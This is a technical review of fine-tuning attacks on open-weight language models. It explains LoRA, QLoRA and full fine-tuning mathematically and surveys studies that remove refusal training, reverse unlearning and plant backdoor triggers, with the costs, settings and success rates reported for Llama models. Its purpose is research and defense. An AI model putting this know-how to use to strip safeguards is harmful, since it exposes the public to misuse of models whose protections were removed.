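# Full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as attacks on the safeguards of open-weight language models

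## What full fine-tuning, LoRA, QLoRA and adapters change in a model

A trained language model is a large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) plus a small program that runs them. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behavior. Companies routinely use it to turn a general model into a coding assistant or a customer-service bot, but it can also remove behavior that a developer trained in to limit misuse. An attacker who has the weights can retrain all of them, which is full-parameter fine-tuning, or leave them unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which is parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). The best-known PEFT method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Researchers call any deliberate change to a model's weights or internal activations that removes a safeguard a tampering attack, and both kinds of fine-tuning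 qualify when used for this purpose.

### What a download contains, and what it leaves behind

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that openness permits more outside research and testing, but finds little research on safety tools made for such models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) points out that a developer cannot recall a released model that later turns out to be dangerous once fine-tuned. This matters more as models become more capable, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

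The usual safeguard inside the weights is refusal training. A model that has only been pretrained continues text on any subject. Developers then gather judgments from people or another model about which answers are safe, and use reinforcement learning to make safe answers, including refusals, more likely. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes this as the primary technical safeguard against malicious use. It mostly changes whether the model answers. The knowledge behind a harmful answer can stay in the weights, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

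Unlearning is training meant to remove specified knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Li and colleagues built an unlearning method called CUT, which later work usually calls RMU. It acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The training pushes activations in a chosen direction on hazardous text and keeps them close to the original model's on harmless text. An unlearned model should be of little use to an attacker even when it does not refuse. A related approach leaves hazardous text out of the pretraining data. Li and colleagues mainly had closed services in mind, where the provider unlearns before serving the model, and they warned that users may restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning.

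A company that serves a model from its own machines can also screen requests, check answers before they go out, close accounts, and inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. These safeguards rely on programs or people separate from the model. Someone who downloads the weights has no reason to use them, and can leave off any filter the developer ships with the weights. Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act before release (alignment-stage defenses), during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. The last two kinds require a central party that controls the process. Open weights have no such party, so only alignment-stage defenses, which the developer builds into the weights before release, are left.

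In this threat model, the attacker has complete access to the weights and activations, chooses the method and data, and can repeat the attack with different settings and keep the most successful result. Nobody monitors the attempts. The developer can add safeguards only before the release and cannot patch copies that others have already downloaded. Hossain and colleagues test under this worst case. They also recognize accidental tampering, where a developer fine-tunes for a harmless purpose and weakens the model's refusals, but the malicious case sets the standard a defense has to meet.

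### Full fine-tuning and LoRA as formulas

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. Take one of them, $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns: it turns $n$ input numbers into $m$ output numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces it with

$$W' = W + \Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ can be any $m \times n$ matrix at all. Training adjusts all $mn$ entries.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, holds $W$ fixed and writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

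$$W' = W + sBA.$$

Here $B$ is $m \times r$, $A$ is $r \times n$, and $s$ is a constant, usually written $\alpha/r$. The inner dimension $r$, called the rank, is normally far smaller than $m$ and $n$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA = 0$ and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. There are $r(m+n)$ numbers to train instead of $mn$.

In the add-on, $A$ reduces the layer's $n$ inputs to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to the $m$ outputs. The change to the layer can therefore depend on only $r$ features of its input and can push the output in only $r$ independent directions. If $Ax = 0$, the add-on leaves the layer's output unchanged. Hu and colleagues guessed that models could still adapt well under this limit, because the change a pretrained model needs for a new task may itself have low rank. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one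 or two could suffice in matrices whose full rank is as high as 12,288.

After training, anyone can compute $W + sBA$ once and store the sum. This merging produces an ordinary model of the original size and speed. An attacker who has removed a model's safeguards can therefore distribute either the complete model or just the adapter, the small file holding $A$ and $B$. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that such an adapter is under 100 MB and that anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model.

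### QLoRA, bottleneck adapters and prefix tuning

LoRA still has to keep the whole frozen model in memory, and QLoRA reduces the memory this takes. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) store each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They choose the 16 values that 4 bits can represent to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to have. Each block of 64 weights shares a scaling constant. At 32 bits each, these constants would add half a bit per weight, so the method compresses them too, reducing the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. During training, the program unpacks the weights to 16 bits whenever it needs to multiply with them, and it passes gradients through them into a 16-bit LoRA adapter. It also moves optimizer data to ordinary computer memory when the graphics card (GPU) briefly runs short. QLoRA trains the same kind of update as LoRA and differs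 only in how it stores the frozen model. Some authors use the name more loosely. Lermen and colleagues worked with 8-bit weights and called the method LoRA, while noting that others would call it QLoRA.

Bottleneck adapters, which predate LoRA, are extra layers, typically one or two per block. Each reduces the signal to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and expands it again. The nonlinear function prevents adapters from being merged into $W$, so they slow the model down. Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 20 to 30 percent on GPT-2 medium when it processed one request at a time. Prefix tuning reserves some positions before the input and trains the activations there, leaving the model's layers unchanged. The trained activations act like a prompt made of arbitrary numbers instead of words. The reserved positions reduce the length available for the actual text. Hu and colleagues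 also found the method hard to train, and adding trainable parameters did not reliably improve its results.

LoRA roughly recovers full fine-tuning when it is applied to every matrix and its rank is raised to that of the original matrices. Bottleneck adapters and prefixes do not approach full fine-tuning as they grow. This makes LoRA the natural method to compare with full fine-tuning, since adjusting its rank can take it from a very small change to a nearly unrestricted one.

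### The first training step

Both methods end in a changed $W'$, but they do not move toward it in the same way, and one step of plain gradient descent is enough to show the difference. Let $G$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to $W'$, an $m \times n$ matrix that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Since $B = 0$ at the start, both methods begin from the same model and face the same $G$. Full fine-tuning makes the change

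$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta G.$$

For LoRA the chain rule gives a gradient of $sGA^\top$ for $B$ and $sB^\top G$ for $A$. The gradient for $A$ contains the factor $B$, which is zero, so $A$ stays put. Only $B$ moves, from zero to $-\eta s G A^\top$. Multiplying out $sBA$ gives

$$\Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta s^2\, G A^\top A.$$

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) derive the same pair of formulas in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. The extra factor $A^\top A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of rank at most $r$. Up to a scale factor, it approximately projects each row of $G$ onto the span of $A$'s $r$ random rows, discarding the rest. It is an exact projection only if those rows are perpendicular and of length one, but random rows in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With $n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, a random projection keeps on average 16/4,096 of the gradient's squared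 length, about 0.4 percent. To first order, the loss still falls by $\eta s^2$ times the squared size of $GA^\top$, which is never negative, and a larger $\eta$ or $s$ can make up for much of the lost length.

On the second step, $B$ is no longer zero, so $A$ starts to move. Because $B$ is of order $\eta$, the movement of $A$ is of order $\eta^2$ and its effect on the product $BA$ is of order $\eta^3$. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) shows that, over any fixed number of steps, the total change is the sum of the full gradients at each step, each multiplied by the initial $A^\top A$, plus terms of order $\eta^3$. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) treats LoRA as gradient compression, which is exact if the trainer freezes $A$ and a leading-order approximation otherwise. Over a long run, the movement of $A$ adds directions to the adapter that its random initialization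 did not contain.

Language models are almost always fine-tuned with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step the result is roughly the gradient's sign, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by about $\eta$. Full fine-tuning then changes $W$ by roughly $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$, and LoRA by roughly $-\eta s\,\mathrm{sign}(GA^\top)A$. The LoRA change still lies in the span of $A$'s rows, but it is no longer a projection of the full fine-tuning step, and it scales with $s$ rather than $s^2$. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the size of the early updates depends on $\alpha$, the initial scale of $A$ and the learning rate of $B$. $A$ can also leave its starting directions much sooner than the $\eta^3$ argument suggests, because Adam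 moves each entry by about $A$'s learning rate per step, however small the gradient.

In the same article, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, consistently across experiments. A tester who compares the two attacks at the same rate is therefore probably using a poor rate for at least one of them.

The finished updates also differ between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues broke weight matrices down into their component directions, ranked by strength, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and code. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions nearly unchanged, while LoRA introduced strong new directions almost perpendicular to every original one, which they named intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics.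 Intruder dimensions also contributed to forgetting, measured as a worse fit to the original training text. In one small model, shrinking them by 30 percent reduced forgetting by a third without lowering task accuracy.

LoRA models generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned models of equal accuracy, but some settings reversed this. Although none of these experiments involved safety training, they suggest that an attacker who wants to keep the model's other abilities intact may get different results from the two methods, and that the settings may matter as much as the method.

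### The numbers for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a model width of 4,096, and a feed-forward inner width of 14,336. Each layer has seven linear modules: four in attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another) and three in the feed-forward network. The adapter sizes at rank 16 are as follows.

| Modules in one layer | Shape | LoRA parameters at rank 16 |
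|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 2 × 131,072 |
| Key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 2 × 81,920 |
| Gate, up and down | 14,336 × 4,096 (down: transposed) | 3 × 294,912 |
| Total per layer | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers, that makes 41.9 million trainable parameters, which is about 0.5 percent of the model and takes up 84 MB at 16 bits each. The same rank on the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 much wider layers, gives 207 million, or 0.3 percent.

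LoRA can adapt all seven modules or only some of them. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues found that this did not match full fine-tuning on large models and that matching it required adapters on every linear layer. The rank made no difference in their tests. Thinking Machines also found that attention-only LoRA performs worse, even with an equal number of trainable parameters. An attack labeled "LoRA" can be stronger or weaker depending on which layers have adapters.

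The methods differ more in how much memory they need. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 16 bytes per trainable parameter for standard mixed-precision training with Adam: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision copy of the weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. Full fine-tuning needs all 16 bytes for every weight. LoRA needs 16 bytes only for each adapter weight and 2 for each frozen weight, which QLoRA reduces to about half a byte.

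| Training memory, without activations | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 17 GB | 143 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16, 4 bits | 5 GB | 39 GB |

These figures are idealized, and conventions for calculating them vary. Dettmers and colleagues put full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at over 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. Their 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model took up 5 GB, more than the roughly 3.5 GB expected from 4 bits per parameter. Every method also needs memory for activations, which grows with the length and number of texts in each training step.

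Full fine-tuning of even the 8B model needs more memory than a single 80 GB data-center GPU has, and the 70B model needs more than a server with eight of them has, unless the trainer uses further memory-saving techniques. QLoRA fits the 70B model on one 48 GB card, at least for short texts. PEFT saves far less time than memory, because the computation still runs through the entire network. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues saw throughput rise from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (word pieces) per second per GPU with LoRA. PEFT mainly lowers the hardware needed to attempt the attack, and Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70B model with one GPU and less than 200 dollars.

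### Measuring a removed safeguard

The simplest measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A classifier marks each answer 1 or 0, and the ASR is the average. The result depends heavily on the classifier. Volkov counts eleven different ASR evaluations in the literature, some of which search for stock refusal phrases while others ask a language model to judge. This difference alone often makes two papers' ASR figures incomparable. Volkov also warns that a model with a high ASR may be producing gibberish, because ASR measures whether the model tries to reply, not the quality of the reply.

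Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to fix this. They had tried to reproduce a published 43 percent success rate against GPT-4, which another team reported for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and scores each answer as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

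A judge model sets "refused" to 0 or 1 and rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. These two ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1 for use in the formula. A refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75.

Souly and colleagues compared the automatic measures with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its ranking of the 17 attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (a rank correlation of −0.39). StrongREJECT was much more accurate. It was off by 0.01 on average and had a rank correlation of 0.85. However, a wrong answer can still score highly on StrongREJECT if it is specific and convincing.

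Neither measure suits an unlearned model, which may answer every question without the knowledge to answer correctly. Researchers therefore use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25 percent. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the public set as 3,668. The questions cover precursors and neighbors of dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues caution that although a low score suggests the model lacks what a weapon-builder would need, a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, since knowing facts is different from combining them into a plan. For tampering, the change in score matters most. If a model scores near 25 percent after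 unlearning and close to its original score after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has removed the safeguard.

A successful attack must also leave the model useful, and training hard enough on harmful data can ruin a model's answers even as it stops refusing. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, tend to lower the quality of its answers even though the weights don't change. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if the model complies more with unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In their main comparison, they allow at most a 10 percent relative drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They concede that not every attack may require this; some misuse needs little skill from the model. By the same rule, a defense succeeds if the model loses its general abilities whenever someone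 fine-tunes it toward harm.

### Is LoRA the weaker attack, and does one defense cover both?

Full fine-tuning can make any weight change $\Delta W$ that a merged LoRA adapter can, so the strongest possible LoRA attack cannot exceed the strongest possible full fine-tuning attack. In practice, attackers run a particular training method on a limited set of examples, and either approach could work better. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. This suggests that LoRA should undo refusals about as well as full fine-tuning if the harmful dataset is small, but restoring unlearned knowledge might require more capacity than a low-rank update has. Because this evidence comes from ordinary training, only measurements of actual attacks can settle whether these predictions hold.

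It is harder to predict whether a defense against one update type also covers the other. If a defense made every set of weights near the released ones safe, protection against full fine-tuning would automatically include protection against LoRA. But developers who build tamper resistance by simulation train the defense only against attacks they run themselves (the train-time adversary), and evaluators later try other attacks on the finished model (the test-time adversary). A simulated full fine-tuning run starts along $-\eta G$, while a LoRA run starts along a compressed version of that update, with a different learning rate and with $W$ frozen. A defense can therefore block the simulated full fine-tuning and still fail against LoRA.

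A model could also withstand LoRA but not full fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues suggested guaranteeing that a model withstands LoRA up to a certain rank, a less ambitious goal than removing dangerous abilities altogether. An attacker would then need as many graphics cards as the next rank or full fine-tuning requires, instead of one.

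## The same harmful data with four types of update: Llama 2-Chat in 2023

Results from ordinary training suggest that LoRA should undo refusals about as well as full fine-tuning when the harmful dataset is small. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this with actual attacks in an appendix to *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Their main experiments fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both lost most of their refusals after training on 100 harmful examples. Llama received full fine-tuning there, and the appendix reports attacks on it using the same data with LoRA, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter. Despite its name, LLaMA-Adapter is related to prefix tuning. It gives the upper layers extra trainable vectors to attend to and scales their effect with a gate that starts at zero, so the model at first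 behaves as before.

### Three datasets and one judge

The first dataset pairs 100 harmful requests with answers that comply. The second, which Qi and colleagues call identity-shift data, trains the model to adopt a persona that puts obedience first. It has ten conversations, none with harmful content. The third is Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, which represents fine-tuning by a user with no bad intent. The team removed 1,902 safety-related examples from it, leaving about 50,000.

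The test consists of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the high-harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. This is stricter than the usual attack success rate, because an answer that neither refuses nor provides what was requested gets a middle score and does not count toward the rate.

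Four of the authors checked the GPT-4 judge on 400 answers. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 when they reduced the scores to harmful or harmless, but 0.54 on the full five-point scale. The high-harmfulness rate counts only answers scored 5, so it depends on the full scale, and the checked answers all came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Small differences between the Llama results are therefore not very reliable.

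| Training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| 10 identity-shift examples | 0% | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

With the explicitly harmful data, full fine-tuning and LoRA differ by two answers out of 330. With the identity-shift data, LoRA trails by 16 answers, or about 5 percentage points, but chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points with this many test requests. So LoRA was about as effective as full fine-tuning in both attacks.

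The comparison has a ceiling, though. Full fine-tuning had already reached 80.3 percent with 50 harmful examples, so the 100-example row compares the methods at a point where more data no longer helped. With ten examples and just five updates to the weights, it reached 50.0 percent. If one update type needs fewer examples than the other, the difference should appear around there, and Qi and colleagues did not run the add-ons at that size. (Why five updates can do so much depends on where refusal sits in the weights.)

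The two weaker add-ons scored lower, and the gap was much larger on the identity-shift data. Those ten conversations contain no harmful answers to imitate, so the attack works only if the model extends its new obedience to requests unlike any in the training data. After prefix tuning, the model apparently did not do this. Its average score was 1.32, close to the 1 that GPT-4 gives a refusal, which suggests that it kept refusing rather than breaking down. Qi and colleagues do not explain why the add-ons differed.

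The order reverses with Alpaca. After training with any of the three add-ons, the model fully complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests, compared with about a sixth after full fine-tuning. Taken at face value, these results make PEFT the more dangerous choice for a well-meaning developer.

### How much the settings explain

Qi and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method in the two attacks, but followed the official recommendations in the Alpaca runs. The recommended batch size, the number of examples used for each update, was 128 for full fine-tuning and 16 for the add-ons, so the add-ons received eight times as many updates in one pass through the data.

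In another experiment, they fully fine-tuned the model on Alpaca with a batch size of 16 and the same learning rate as before. The high-harmfulness rate rose from 16.1 to 23.6 percent, within five answers of LoRA's result. With a learning rate two and a half times as high, it reached 46.4 percent, well above every add-on in the table. Across the eight combinations of learning rate and batch size they tried, the rate ranged from 15.8 to 46.4 percent. The reversal on harmless data is thus mostly, and perhaps entirely, a result of the recommended settings.

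The number of updates cannot fully explain the results, because five passes through Alpaca at the larger batch size gave a lower rate (13.0 percent) than one pass. Qi and colleagues suspect that long training overfits the model, which makes it worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. They also suspect that small batches weaken the safeguards because they produce larger and less stable updates.

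Later work on harmless fine-tuning is another reason not to read much into that row. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four model families on ordinary conversations, producing 235 variants, but did no full fine-tuning for comparison. Models tuned with LoRA or IA³, a method that trains only scaling factors, were generally safer than those tuned with two methods that train artificial prompt vectors, whereas Qi and colleagues had found hardly any difference here between LoRA and prefix tuning. The results also depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3 was comparatively stable, Gemma lost the most safety, and Qwen gained a little. Of the nearly 50,000 add-ons that Taraghi and colleagues counted on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, 96 percent were LoRA adapters.

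The attack rows are more reliable because Qi and colleagues searched for settings, but they list only the ones they ended with, so it is unclear how thorough the search was. Poorly chosen settings can make an attack look harmless. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a LoRA attack on a model with no special defense succeeded on 1.3 percent of requests at one learning rate and 67.5 percent at a learning rate five times higher. Quadrupling the LoRA rank at the lower learning rate raised success only to 8.9 percent.

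Prefix tuning may have failed on the identity-shift data because the method is too limited for the attack, or because the team did not find settings that work. Hu and colleagues had already reported that prefix tuning is hard to train. Too little training seems a less likely cause, at least on the explicitly harmful data, where prefix tuning went through the examples six times as often as full fine-tuning and still reached only about half its rate. The match between LoRA and full fine-tuning is easier to accept because neither attack obviously failed, though a better search for settings could raise either number.

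The appendix also leaves out how each type of update affected the model's general abilities. Qi and colleagues report no scores for the Llama models on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on that test fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after the model was trained on the 100 harmful examples.

### A vision-language model that lost more safety with LoRA

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA on identical data. It compared versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, trained with each method. LLaVA-v1.5's developers made it by training Vicuna, a text-only chat model, on images and text. The researchers sent text-only requests to each version and to the original Vicuna.

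The figures below are attack success rates in percent. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions, which the team tested both as written and with an added demand that the model begin its reply agreeably. The team also used 200 unsafe questions from XSTest. For the "cleaned" versions, Zong and colleagues removed harmful samples from the training data and trained again.

| Model and test | Vicuna | Full | LoRA | Full, cleaned | LoRA, cleaned |
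|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 7B, AdvBench with added demand | 69.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 7B, XSTest | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13B, AdvBench | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 13B, AdvBench with added demand | 49.8 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
| 13B, XSTest | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With the original data, LoRA is less safe in every row, by 2 to 8 points. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem surprising, since training fewer parameters might be expected to preserve more of the earlier safety training. They attribute the result to unsafe samples in the supposedly harmless data. An automatic classifier found 247, and they think the true number is higher. They argue that LoRA learns more readily than full fine-tuning from a small dataset, so it picks up these few samples more easily and overwrites the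 refusals.

The results for the cleaned versions mostly supported this idea. The gap shrank to under 3 points in five of the six rows, and in three of those LoRA was slightly safer. Only the 13B model on XSTest still had most of its gap, which amounts to eight questions. All the cleaned models remained less safe than Vicuna, so training on harmless data also accounts for some of the loss of safety.

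The result supports the explanation's claim about the data better than its claim about LoRA. If the gap arose only because LoRA made larger changes to the model, one would expect much of it to survive the cleaning. But a high learning rate could also help a model learn from rare samples, and holding the data fixed does not rule that out. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each method, and its results count against a general advantage for LoRA on small datasets. Zong and colleagues also used a crude measure, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues found that this kind of scoring exaggerates harm.

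### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, looked for a theoretical reason LoRA might react differently to bad training data. In their setting, an attacker slips bad examples into data that someone else trains on. Untargeted poisoning, such as wrong labels on random examples, aims to make the model worse overall. A backdoor teaches the model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger.

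Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of a model's gradients on two examples. It measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on the other. Let $h(x)$ be the input that a layer receives when the model processes example $x$. For a single layer, full fine-tuning contributes the term $h(x)^\top h(x')$ to the kernel and LoRA contributes $h(x)^\top A^\top A\,h(x')$. The difference is

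$$h(x)^\top (A^\top A - I)\,h(x').$$

The same $A^\top A$ compresses LoRA's first gradient step. With the usual initialization and a rank $r$ far below the input width $n$, $r$ of its eigenvalues are near 1/3 and the other $n - r$ are zero. The layer's LoRA term therefore starts with about a third of the strength in $r$ directions and none in the others.

Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA should resist backdoors better than full-parameter fine-tuning does, but untargeted poisoning worse. A backdoor works best when the examples with the trigger can change the model without disturbing what it does on clean examples, so the gradients of the two sets should be nearly perpendicular. LoRA leaves less room for this because it has fewer directions available. The wrong labels used in untargeted poisoning do the most damage when their gradients overlap with those of the clean examples, and fewer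 directions make overlap more likely.

The experiments mostly support the theory. They used BERT-large, an older text-classification model, on six yes-or-no tasks, with five runs per condition and a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for full fine-tuning. As the share of wrong labels grew, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning did, clearly on some tasks and barely on others. It did up to 30 percent better against backdoors. Raising the rank made LoRA more robust to wrong labels and less robust to backdoors, as predicted. But the high-rank runs also used the lower learning rate of full fine-tuning, which might by itself reduce how many wrong labels a model learns.

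The theory also treats $A$ as fixed, but in practice it changes during training. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why the initial scale of $A$ hardly affected poisoning, contrary to their prediction.

In an experiment closer to the removal of safeguards, the team trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on Alpaca with 2 percent poisoned examples, so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests. Three kinds of backdoor succeeded 90.9, 92.9 and 86.9 percent of the time with full fine-tuning, and 84.8, 88.9 and 84.8 percent with LoRA. All six figures are whole multiples of 1/99, which suggests 99 test requests and gaps of six, four and two answers. LoRA's lower success rates fit the theory, but chance could explain gaps this small, and LoRA offers little protection when the model still complies at least 84.8 percent of the time.

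Planting hidden behavior is also harder than removing refusal. A backdoored model has to comply when the trigger is present and refuse when it is absent, so the training has to teach the model both behaviors and when to use each. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can train on compliant answers alone. Qi and colleagues tried both attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing refusals with 100 harmful examples gave a high-harmfulness rate of 91.8 percent. Their backdoored model, trained on the same number of harmful examples plus 100 refusals, reached 63.3 percent with the trigger and 4.2 percent without it.

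Someone who plants a backdoor through poisoned data also has less control than an attacker with open weights, because the developer runs the training and can choose LoRA partly for its resistance to backdoors. With open weights, the attacker runs the training and picks the update type and rank, and so can avoid any protection that a low rank would give. Backdoors matter more when an attacker passes the finished model on to others, because a backdoored model can look safe in an ordinary test.

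Of the two attacks, untargeted poisoning may be more relevant to the loss of refusals. If LoRA is more sensitive to a small share of bad examples, that would fit the LLaVA result, where a few hundred harmful samples hurt the LoRA versions more. The link is speculative because Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on classification tasks and did not try to remove a safeguard.

### Comparisons that tune each method separately

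Most studies of safety after fine-tuning do not choose a separate learning rate for each update type. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments once with fixed settings, because of the cost, and have generally not tested different learning rates.

The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA tends to close when researchers tune both methods. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognize unsafe prompts, with up to 15 runs per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they used the same search to choose both learning rates for one of their two model types, the methods were equivalent within a margin set beforehand. Similarly, earlier studies had often shown gains for LoRA variants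 under fixed or narrowly tuned settings. *Learning Rate Matters* re-tested nine variants with wide searches and concluded that plain LoRA may be enough.

Thinking Machines found that large batches can hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, regardless of LoRA's rank, although both methods did best with small batches. The attacks by Qi and colleagues used batches of ten or fewer, so batch size probably did not put LoRA at a disadvantage.

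None of these experiments removed a safeguard. *Token Buncher* (2025) did compare full fine-tuning and LoRA as attacks, using the same learning rate for both when it trained on harmful answers. LoRA removed less safety and preserved more general ability, as one would expect if the shared rate was too low for LoRA. Raising the rate made the LoRA attack more successful but sharply reduced the model's general performance. With reinforcement learning in place of harmful answers, full fine-tuning was still slightly more effective, whereas Thinking Machines had found no difference between the methods when using reinforcement learning to teach mathematics.

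Because harmfulness trades off against general ability, the highest harmfulness score is a poor guide for choosing settings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose choosing settings by how well the model learns a task with checkable answers before comparing safety. For example, when they fine-tuned models with LoRA on harmless data, some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe.

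The equivalent for an attack is to tune each update type separately and accept only settings that leave the model useful. Hossain and colleagues did something close to this across 21 models in 2026.

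## Removing the safety training of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with LoRA, and what it cost

Qi and colleagues compared full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters, which a research group can fully fine-tune on a single server. At 70 billion parameters, full fine-tuning needs more memory than eight 80 GB GPUs have in total, while LoRA on a quantized copy needs only one GPU. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used quantized LoRA to remove nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 model for less than 200 dollars. In 2024, Volkov removed the safety training from the Llama 3 model of the same size for less than three dollars of GPU time.

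### Llama 2-Chat on one GPU

According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), Meta hired more than 350 people for the first of three stages of Llama 2's safety training, and the company's testers spent several months trying to provoke harmful answers.

Lermen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 8-bit copies of the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models to undo this safety training. Their training data paired synthetic harmful requests with answers that comply. The 200 dollars covered both generating this data and renting the GPU. At 8 bits per weight, a 70B model takes 70 to 80 GB, so it barely fits on an 80 GB card.

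The team tested the result on AdvBench and on RefusalBench, its own set of 783 harmful requests in seven categories.

| Test | Llama 2-Chat 70B | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, refusals out of 783 | 744 | 5 |
| AdvBench, refusals out of 520 | nearly all | 5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

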